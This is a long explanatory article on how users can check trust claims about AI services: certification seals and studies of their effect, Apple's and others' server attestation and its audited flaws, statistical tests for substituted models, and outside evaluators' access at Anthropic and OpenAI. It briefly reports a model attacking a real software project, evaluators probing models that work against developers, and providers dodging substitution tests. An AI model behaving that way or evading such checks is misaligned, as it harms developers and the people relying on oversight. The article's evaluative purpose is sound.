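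The more convincing part of the reply is that the two organisations measured different things. TRUSTe certified that a site told users how it used their data and gave them a choice, while SiteAdvisor looked for behaviour that people dislike. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. The seal may therefore have been accurate, but few visitors would have read those rules, and many probably took the seal as a sign that the site was safe. TRUSTe also wrote that, as an accreditation programme, it "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". That is a strange policy for a seal, because a certifier that gives doubtful sites the benefit of the doubt doesn't protect users.

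Edelman had named four bad sites on TRUSTe's list. One was MaxMoolah, which offered "free" gifts and where signing up led to 485 emails a week. TRUSTe answered that MaxMoolah and another of the four had since left the programme. According to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, MaxMoolah had held the seal for at least 13 months before leaving. TRUSTe said that a third site, FunWebProducts, had never been certified and was listed because of a database error. Edelman replied that at least some of the wrongly listed sites had been there for 17 months or longer, and he named six near-identical sites that seemed to have been listed through the same error.

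This error barely affects the main result. Even if all seven sites were among the 50 failures and none had been certified, the failure rate for TRUSTe's members would still be 4.7%. The error matters more for what a user can verify, because the obvious way to check a seal directly is to look it up on the issuer's own list, and anyone who looked up FunWebProducts would have got the wrong answer.

In November 2014 TRUSTe settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived consumers. TRUSTe had promised to recheck its members every year, but the FTC said it had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also said TRUSTe had let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, when its yearly fee could be thousands of dollars. Users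 could not have discovered the missed checks, because a seal looks the same whether or not anyone has repeated the inspection.

### Whether labels make people trust AI systems more

Research on seals for AI has mostly examined whether people respond to them. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 Swiss adults, representative of the population in age and gender. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as planning a route, and one high-stakes use, such as screening job applicants or diagnosing illness. They rated how much they would trust each system, from 0 to 100. They then rated both systems again, assuming that each had received the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark.

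Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use them. When asked who should award such a label, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. The non-profit foundation that owns the label contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the cost of the sample, but did not help design the study or analyse the results.

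The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, the reliability of the service and fair treatment of users. Reliability here means, for example, that the provider works to keep the service running, not that the answers are right. In 12 interviews that Scharowski and colleagues held before the survey, some people noticed that the label didn't cover accuracy. One wanted it to show whether an AI system had been right 99% of the time or only 80%, and some worried that a label without such figures could encourage "blind trust".

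Labels had larger effects in two of the three experiments on fictional AI systems that de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Black Boxes*. In the first experiment, 128 people read about MyJob, an AI system that decides which job applicants get an interview, and about half also saw a label for trustworthy AI. The label raised trust in MyJob's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, used the same system and added a more detailed label listing seven principles of trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. This time the simple label raised that trust by 2.1 points and the detailed one by 2.6.

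The two MyJob labels differed only in the list of principles. Adding seven lines of text to a label takes almost no effort, so a private certifier with low standards could gain the same extra trust as a strict one.

Other experiments found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, registered their plans in advance and found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, though trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals for *verification*, meaning a mathematical proof that a system has some property, although they understood these seals least.

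*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people who get verification may not make much use of it. In the study, 520 people imagined investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. For a second group, a reliable agency had certified that the adviser's processes were unbiased, and for a third, a proof guaranteed that it would take the investor's preferences into account. The fourth group got a certified human adviser. Participants said how much money they would hand over and how much they trusted the adviser.

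The adviser's credentials made almost no difference to trust. The median investment was higher with the verified adviser (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but the study reports this only as a description of its sample. Its abstract gives the whole inheritance as €10,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The only clear effect was on how well people felt they understood the adviser.

Afterwards, Tausch and colleagues told participants that their investment had either succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. A single investment can do well or badly by luck, so its result should have affected trust less than a proof that cautious investors will always get a low-risk portfolio. Such a proof doesn't promise good returns, but it covers every customer and every answer they might give.

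### Why the results conflict

These experiments differ most in what they told people about the certifier. In the third of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, participants read that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts verified that the system met the criteria, and they had no reason to doubt this. It would be surprising if people didn't trust an AI system more after being told, in effect, that experts had found it trustworthy. Wischnewski and colleagues' seals worked only for people who trusted the issuer, which is consistent with the idea that a label's effect depends on belief in the certifier. But people who trust institutions may also differ in other ways from those who don't, so it isn't certain that trust in the issuer made the difference.

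The survey by Scharowski and colleagues probably overstates the label's effect, because the same people rated the same system twice and only the label had changed. Most participants could have guessed what the researchers were looking for. De Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups and still found effects, so such guessing can't be the whole explanation.

A seal's effect may also depend on how much people already trust the system. Tausch and colleagues describe earlier work on a "trust tipping point", above which a seal adds nothing because people already trust the product. This could explain why the Swiss label had a larger effect for medical diagnosis and hiring, where trust started lower, than for music and route planning. However, the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, with 846 people in Britain, compared a hiring system with a music recommender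 and found that the stakes made no significant difference.

The size of the effect is uncertain even within one research team's work. The same simple label on the same fictional system raised trust in its competence by one point in the first experiment and by two in the second. The third experiment used the detailed label with a broader sample, and the gain was 0.8 points. A company that adds a seal to its chatbot can't predict much from these figures, except that the seal is unlikely to reduce users' trust.

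### Trust in products that don't exist

None of these experiments can show whether the extra trust was deserved, because the systems were hypothetical and had no actual quality to judge. Such designs are common in the field, and *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) also used hypothetical products to study labels about data security and privacy. A rise in trust from 49 to 58 is an improvement only if the label goes mostly to good systems.

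Treating the Swiss ratings as percentages of confidence allows a rough calculation. The rise from 49% to 58% is justified if good systems carry the label about 1.4 times as often as bad ones. If the label were as poor a guide as TRUSTe's seal, confidence should have fallen from 49% to about 30%. Participants' trust rose even though they couldn't know which kind of label they were seeing.

To test whether people rely on AI systems appropriately, researchers have to give them systems that are sometimes wrong and watch when they follow the advice. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises such an experiment, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The researchers varied both whether the system had a certificate and how reliable it was. Before using the system, people trusted it more if it was certified (3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 if it wasn't)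 and were slightly less inclined to watch it closely.

Once people had used the system, the certificate no longer directly affected their trust, which depended mostly on how reliable the system had been. People felt more let down when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this lowered their trust. So users can correct for a misleading certificate when they see the system's mistakes. They usually don't see the mistakes in advice about a painkiller, so the certificate's initial boost to trust could last much longer.

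One result favours certificates, because people using the unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it was certified. But appropriate reliance also means rejecting wrong advice, which users can't identify from a certificate.

Telling people how accurate systems are seems to work better, at least when they have several to choose from. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with ten AI systems, some good and some bad. In each round, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or pass it to a system of their choice. Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw each system's accuracy score but not a second score for the quality of its data, which also affected its performance.

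Without any information, people used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when most were bad. Showing the accuracy score helped them avoid the bad systems. The improvement was large enough to make up for having twice as many bad systems, though it shrank when bad systems dominated the market. The score changed which system people picked but not how often they used AI overall.

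Erlei and colleagues also showed one group both scores. These people avoided the bad systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions, although the good systems were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they would have by delegating every decision. So even with complete and honest information about quality, people relied on the systems less than they should have, and a seal contains much less information than two scores.

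The market was also simpler than the real one, because the scores were accurate and applied to the tasks people had to do. A developer's own figures may be inaccurate and may not apply to a user's tasks.

### What people make of a missing label

De Almeida and colleagues' third experiment also examined products without a label. Each participant rated two fictional systems. For one group, only the first system had a label, while for the other group neither did. The first group rated the second system's competence at 3.9 out of 7, while the other group rated the same system at 4.2. The first group was also less willing to use it.

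The researchers told both groups that the unlabelled system had not received a certificate. This rules out the possibility that one group didn't know labels existed. But it also draws more attention to the missing label than most real products would, since a chatbot's website doesn't normally mention the seals it lacks.

Trusting unlabelled systems less is reasonable only if good systems usually have the label. Suppose that 10% of good AI systems and 2% of bad ones are certified. A user who thinks a system is 50% likely to be good should raise that to 83% on seeing the label, but lower it only to 48% if the label is missing, because nearly every system lacks one. Scharowski and colleagues note that a product may lack a voluntary label because it failed the audit or because nobody audited it.

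### Seals on AI systems in late 2026

De Almeida and colleagues note that no single certification label for AI has worldwide official recognition. Existing seals cover quite different things, so a user who sees one needs to find out whether it concerns the product or the company.

*ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its work on AI, for instance by assessing risks, assigning responsibilities and reviewing its own procedures. Independent certification bodies audit companies against it and issue certificates. SimeonOnSecurity, a computer security blog, compares it with ISO 27001, an older standard for information security, and points out that companies certified under that standard still suffer breaches. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 conscientiously and still sell a chatbot that is often wrong about medicines, as long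 as it had documented the risk and reviewed it on schedule.

A user can look up many of these certificates by company name in IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates for management systems. Not every certificate is in it, but some companies publish theirs on their own websites. The certificate's scope describes the activities that the auditors covered. It is worth reading because a large company may hold a certificate for its cloud services that doesn't cover the chatbot in its phone app.

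*CE marking* is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European Union rules. It has long appeared on toys and electrical goods, and the EU's AI Act extends it to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, the provider assesses the system itself, even though the mark looks like an inspector's stamp. Providers will have to enter most of these systems in a public EU database, where users will be able to look them up.

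The Act originally applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, a hiring system on sale in December 2026 doesn't need the mark, so a job applicant can't conclude anything from its absence. General-purpose chatbots aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so most people are unlikely to see a CE mark on theirs even after 2027.

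If the man with the blood-pressure tablet lives in the EU and uses an app sold for checking drug interactions, medical device law already requires the app to carry a CE mark. An outside body has to assess all but the lowest-risk software of this kind, and that body's four-digit number appears beside the mark. He can look up the number in the European Commission's list of approved bodies. This is better evidence than any general AI seal because it concerns the job he wants the app to do.

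A CE mark is easy to copy. Scharowski and colleagues note that some manufacturers have put it on products that don't meet EU standards. Other organisations responded by introducing extra quality labels, which left consumers with more marks to tell apart.

Private seals vary even more. Know Center (2026), an Austrian research centre that describes itself as an independent qualifying body, awards a "Trustworthy AI" seal to AI tools, services, systems and models, so the seal is closer to a product certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 is. The Digital Trust Label from the Swiss survey also applies to a particular service, such as a chatbot. Outside auditors check the service against the criteria, a separate committee reviews their report, and the company has to fix any problems before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two more audits in that time.

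Three years is a long time between audits of a chatbot, because its developer may replace the underlying model several times in that time. These changes matter more for criteria about the quality of the answers than for criteria such as encryption, which can stay the same when the model changes. A user who finds a seal on a chatbot's website should look for the product's name, the version and the date on the issuer's site, because anyone can copy the image. It also helps to check whether the issuer publishes the names of products that have lost the seal. TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years were a better guide to how closely it was checking than its reassuringly long membership list.

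## Checks made by the user's device: Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's phones and computers run a new check whenever they send certain AI requests to the company's Private Cloud Compute servers, whereas a certification seal may rest on an old inspection. The device is designed not to send the request if the check fails.

Suppose the man with the blood-pressure tablet asks his iPhone to summarise a long email from his clinic. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that Apple's devices proofread text themselves but send it to a server for a summary. Apple promises that the server uses the email only for that request and then deletes it, and that nobody else can read it. He can't check this from the summary, which would be the same if the server had kept a copy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says that with ordinary cloud AI services, even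 security researchers generally can't verify such a promise.

Encryption protects the email on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it to summarise it. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). So Apple tries to prove which program will read the email.

### How the phone decides whether to send the email

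The proof is an attestation, a statement from the server's hardware of which software it is running. Apple's design works like this:

1. When a server starts, its security hardware allows only software that Apple has signed, and records a short fingerprint of that software.
2. The server presents a signed statement containing the fingerprint. Apple has certified the server's keys after inspecting the machine, with an outside observer monitoring the process.
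3. The phone receives a list of available servers. It checks their certificates and looks for their fingerprints in a public log of software releases.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the email so that only those servers can read it. If not, it doesn't send the email.
5. The server returns the summary and deletes the email. It also discards the keys to its storage whenever it restarts, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

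A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple. This makes it hard for someone who has broken into one server to steer a particular person's requests to that server.

### Hashes and the public log

The fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a fixed-length number that a formula calculates from a file of any size. With SHA-256, a widely used formula, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If Apple changed one line of the server's software, its hash would no longer match the old entry in the log.

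A *transparency log* is a public list whose keeper can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. Suppose three releases have the hashes 12, 45 and 31 (real ones are far longer). The log's running total starts at 0. For each release, the keeper multiplies the total by 7, adds the hash and keeps the last two digits. The total becomes 12, then 29, then 34. If the keeper later replaces 45 with 46, the final total becomes 41, so anyone who wrote down the 34 can detect the change.

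With arithmetic this simple, the keeper could hide the change by also replacing 31 with 24, which brings the total back to 34. Real logs use cryptographic hashes, which make it impractical to find such a replacement. They usually arrange the hashes in a tree so a phone can confirm one entry without downloading the whole list.

A dishonest log keeper could still show researchers one list and a victim's phone another. Apple forbids this in its rules for a different kind of log, which records website certificates. To detect it, people in different places have to compare the lists they are shown.

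### Who verifies what

The phone checks only that the server's software is on the list. Someone has to examine the software to find out whether it deletes emails. Apple publishes every release for researchers to inspect, along with tools for running it on a Mac. It also pays between $50,000 and $1 million for reports of serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*.

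Apple allows itself up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software, so phones may send emails to a release that no outsider has examined. But Apple can't quietly remove a release from the list, so if researchers later found that it had kept emails, they would have lasting evidence.

The man can use his own device to look up the status of the servers' software in the transparency logs, but he would need a specialist to tell him what that software does with his email. He also relies on Apple to make a phone that performs the check and a server chip that reports accurately. The security company Trail of Bits called the design "exceptional" in *PCC* (2024), but thought the guarantees to users were limited because Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestations.

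To fake the proof, someone outside Apple would have to defeat the security hardware or get a malicious release onto the list. Apple could fake it much more easily, since it certifies the servers and writes the phone's software. The main deterrent is the chance that an employee or a researcher would expose the fake. The check is therefore strong evidence that hackers or rogue employees haven't faked the proof, but weaker evidence that Apple hasn't.

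Unlike a seal, the check protects people who have never heard of it, because their phone will not send an email if the check fails.

### What outside examination has found

Dittmar and colleagues took apart the software on Apple's phones and computers and found that it uses the published method. They also found departures from Apple's documentation. For example, the phone gains access to the service with "one-time" tokens, but the servers accepted the same token between two and five times. The servers also skipped some of the documented checks on tokens. Data stored with the tokens could link several requests from one user, although only the server that handles the request receives all the data needed to do so. These faults affect who can use the service and how well it hides users' identities, but not whether the server keeps users' emails.

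Apple publishes only part of the source code, the form in which programmers write software. It also doesn't provide a *reproducible build*, which would let researchers turn that code into exactly the program Apple runs and compare the hashes. Instead, they have to work out what the finished program does, which is much slower. Dittmar and colleagues also found that the phone doesn't tell users when it sends a request to the cloud and has no setting to keep all AI requests on the device.

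In May 2026 Apple disclosed a flaw in the servers' software that could have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists every release before the fix as affected. The outside researcher who reported the flaw received $150,000, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*. Paying outsiders to inspect the software had helped find the flaw, but phones had accepted the flawed releases because the servers were running the software on the list.

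Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small model of such a system to show that the phone's check can succeed even when a program secretly keeps the user's data. They wrote two programs that process photographs and listed both in the log. The programs passed the same checks and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data on each photograph, enough for the researchers to rebuild a small version of it almost perfectly.

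The experiment shows that users' privacy depends heavily on the inspection of published software, a step it left out and which might have exposed the second program. Inspectors also need to look for more than stored photographs or emails, because a program can delete the originals and keep data calculated from them. The experiment didn't use Apple's servers and doesn't show that Apple keeps anyone's data.

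### Similar systems from Meta and Google

Meta built a similar system so that WhatsApp users could get AI summaries of their encrypted messages. Google's system, Private AI Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for a phone.

| | Apple | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What checks the attestation | The user's device | The WhatsApp app | Google's own servers |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Cloudflare, an outside company | Google |
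| What outsiders can inspect | Every release, but only part of the source code | Some of the software, with full reproducibility still difficult in 2026 | Hashes of the software, with more planned as of November 2025 |

Meta hired two security companies, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to examine its system. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes how Cloudflare keeps the log while another company, Fastly, hides users' identities from Meta. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 findings from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits.

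Eight of the flaws Trail of Bits found could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that some of these flaws would have left the attestation looking valid. For example, the servers loaded some settings after computing the software's hash, so a malicious insider could have changed what the software did without changing the hash. The attestation also carried no proof of when the server had made it, so an attacker who broke into one server once could have kept its attestation and shown it to other users indefinitely.

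Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, explaining why. The audit is good evidence that the system improved, but it also shows that a successful check would have meant little before the fixes.

Google's phones trust a key that Google has built into their software, rather than checking the server's attestation themselves. Google's central systems let a server use the matching key only after checking its attestation. Anderson and colleagues, who reviewed the system for NCC Group, concluded that Google had robustly protected users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. They considered this exception unavoidable, because whoever designs the hardware could always build in a way to copy the data.

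Google commissioned the review, which took 100 person-days and didn't cover the phone apps or the underlying confidential-computing platform. The most notable problems were rated low. One could have helped an attacker identify users from the timing of their requests, though Google replied that heavy traffic makes this difficult in practice. Google also lets Pixel owners check for themselves, in their phone's network logs, when the phone has used the service.

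### Weaknesses in the hardware

All these systems depend on chips that keep data secret even from the people who run the servers. Researchers have published physical attacks on this kind of protection in both AMD and Intel processors. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks, so Meta had to add controls over which processors its system would trust. A user can therefore rely on a valid attestation only to the extent that the building housing the server is secure.

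Apple originally used only its own chips, but in June 2026 it began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that combine chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Attestation of the parts that could leak data relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so compromising one shouldn't be enough to forge it. Apple also keeps a permanent public record of the hardware. But Husain and Nguyen point out that users now depend on more suppliers, and Apple said the new servers would get all the protections gradually over the summer.

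The promise also matters more than it did in 2024. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) explains that Apple's new assistant needs deep access to personal data to carry out tasks across a user's apps. A leak could therefore reveal much more than one email from a clinic.

### Which model is answering

Users of a chatbot also can't see which model is answering them. A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly using a smaller one. It can also *quantise* the expensive model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it needs less computing power. Asking the model doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that models usually gave only a family name and a developer, and almost never correctly reported their size or whether they were quantised.

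Researchers can instead compare the service's answers with those of a genuine copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a statistical problem. One answer proves little because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, but two copies of the same model should give the same answers in the same proportions.

Suppose someone repeatedly asks both to pick blue or red. The genuine copy picks blue 70% of the time and the service picks it 40% of the time. Two answers from the genuine copy will match 58% of the time, two from the service 52%, and one from each only 46%. The test combines these figures:

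distance = 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18.

If the two always answered in the same proportions, the distance would be zero. With a limited number of answers it will rarely be exactly zero, so the researcher pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the distance again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a distance as large as the original one.

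Gao and colleagues used the same method on longer texts. They measured how alike two answers were by counting the positions with the same character or token. They collected about 200 to 250 answers from each side, an average of ten for each of 20 to 25 prompts. In simulations, the test detected quantised models and models with hidden watermarks in their text a median of 77.4% of the time.

In summer 2024 they tested 31 services from nine companies. Each service sold access to one of four Llama models that Meta had released for anyone to download. Eleven of the services (35%) gave significantly different answers from Meta's version, when fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. Some differed from it as much as a different model would. A difference doesn't prove fraud, because a company may have quantised the model or set it up incorrectly. Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies,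 Together AI, whose services all passed. The study disclosed this connection, and the company didn't learn of the results before publication.

Cai and colleagues showed that a dishonest company could avoid detection by using a quantised substitute for only a fifth of requests. A test like Gao's then did no better than chance. The company could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The researchers concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a company determined to cheat, and recommended attestation instead. In their trial, secure hardware reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, so the use of attestation depends mainly on whether companies choose to offer it.

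### Substitutes in 2026, and a cheaper test

The risk is greater with resellers that have no agreement with the model's developer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. It tested 24 reseller-model combinations from three of the resellers. Eleven (46%) failed a check of whether the answers matched the advertised model, and three more differed substantially from it. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers.

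These three services were popular ones, not a random sample, and the findings don't apply to the official ChatGPT or Gemini apps. The results matter to someone who uses a cheap app that advertises a famous model, because the app's maker may have bought access from a reseller. Zhang and colleagues note that even answers matching a particular model are evidence, not proof, that the app is running it.

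Testing has become very cheap. The test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with only a few possible answers, such as picking a number or a colour, because different models tend to give different answers. It asks five such questions 250 times in total and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, but it can raise a false alarm when a company has changed only the model's settings or standing instructions.

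Ordinary users could therefore afford to run these tests, but they would need a trusted source for the genuine model, a way to send hundreds of requests automatically, and enough statistics to interpret the results. Someone using a developer's own app has no more official version of the model to compare it with. Most people have to rely on specialists to test services and publish the results, which may not hold after the next update.

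A user can still roughly compare a chatbot's current behavior with its past behavior. If it picks the number seven in 16 of 20 new conversations one month and in five of 20 the next, something has probably changed, though the change could be in its instructions rather than the model. The man who scored his chatbot on 30 questions would then have a reason to restart his tally. If the picks stay the same, he has only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

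### A genuine model can still be wrong

Even a perfect check of the software and the model would leave him uncertain about the painkiller, because the attestation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's cloud model on a standard exam of general knowledge. It scored somewhat below Apple's published results and did worse in some subjects than others, but the phone would accept the server whatever the subject of the question.

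Knowing which model is running doesn't ensure that it will behave safely either. The UK AI Security Institute knew which model it was testing when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July 2026.

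## Reports by outside evaluators: the access agreements of 2026

Finding out how a known model behaves can take months of testing and access to records that companies keep private. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators into their offices to do this work. A user who reads their reports relies on the evaluator's judgement, much as Hardwig's patient relies on a second doctor's opinion of the first. But the company being evaluated chooses the evaluator, decides which records to hand over and can remove passages from the report.

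Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst failures can happen while a company uses a model internally, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems work against their developers, has an interest in getting more access, but its argument is sound because a test of the finished model can't show what happened during training.

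### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, nearly the same access as its own risk team. The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. The six have company computers and desks, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the design of the models, because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors and could accidentally leak the information.

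METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as confidential intellectual property, and makes the final decision on what falls into them. METR can tell readers how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators get less information, and those on the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Five days later, METR published a review written under older terms, which let Anthropic block the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic did neither, although the review was critical. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by Anthropic's models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After seeing the unpublished version of Anthropic's report,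 METR considered some risks higher than the public version suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

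The redactions leave readers with METR's conclusion and only part of its evidence, so even a specialist can't fully check the reasoning. The redaction notice is useful because without it readers might assume the published evidence was complete. For this report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, which seems broader than the categories it described in October. METR had started the work in August, before the new terms were announced.

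### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations but describes narrower access than Altman promised. The organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

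| Evaluator | What its staff can see | What the public should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, with an account of what Apollo couldn't assess |
| METR | Outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model through rewards | An assessment of misbehaviour in that run |
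| Transluce | A few models, their raw reasoning and some internal tests | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, although the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, is unusually clear about the restrictions on Transluce's access. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report. Transluce will tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

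Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms of the agreement. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

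Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce agrees that its own access isn't comparable. The public can't yet judge the results, because Transluce's six weeks began only in early December and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

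### Who pays the evaluators

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its eleven-week assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides equipment and a place to work. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A user reading Apollo's or Goodfire's findings can check for a statement about payment like Transluce's.

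Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic said in the announcement that money from a shared fund or a government would be better. Neither source exists yet. Akinai adds that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy.

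An evaluator that refuses payment can still have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR still isn't independent. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and says an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside. He also objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has over it.

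Gyges wrote before the October announcement, and METR's criticisms since then count against the idea that it simply protects its friends. But his point about authority still holds, because even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company's permission to come back next year, so access can influence it much as a fee would.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in India measured how far such incentives can distort a report. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A certifier paid by the firms it certifies has the same conflict of interest, as TRUSTe did. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms for about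 half of 473 factories over two years:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers measured a random fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust in their smoke. The true figure was 59%. If every factory reported over the limit really was, then so were 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report. A clean report should therefore have raised a neighbour's confidence that a factory complied from 41% to only 44%.

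Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, a clean report would have meant about an 80% chance that the factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Some auditors worked under both sets of terms and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest people.

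The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a qualified auditor can produce nearly worthless reports when the client chooses and pays the auditor, and that the same auditor can produce much better ones under other terms.

### What the AI agreements lack

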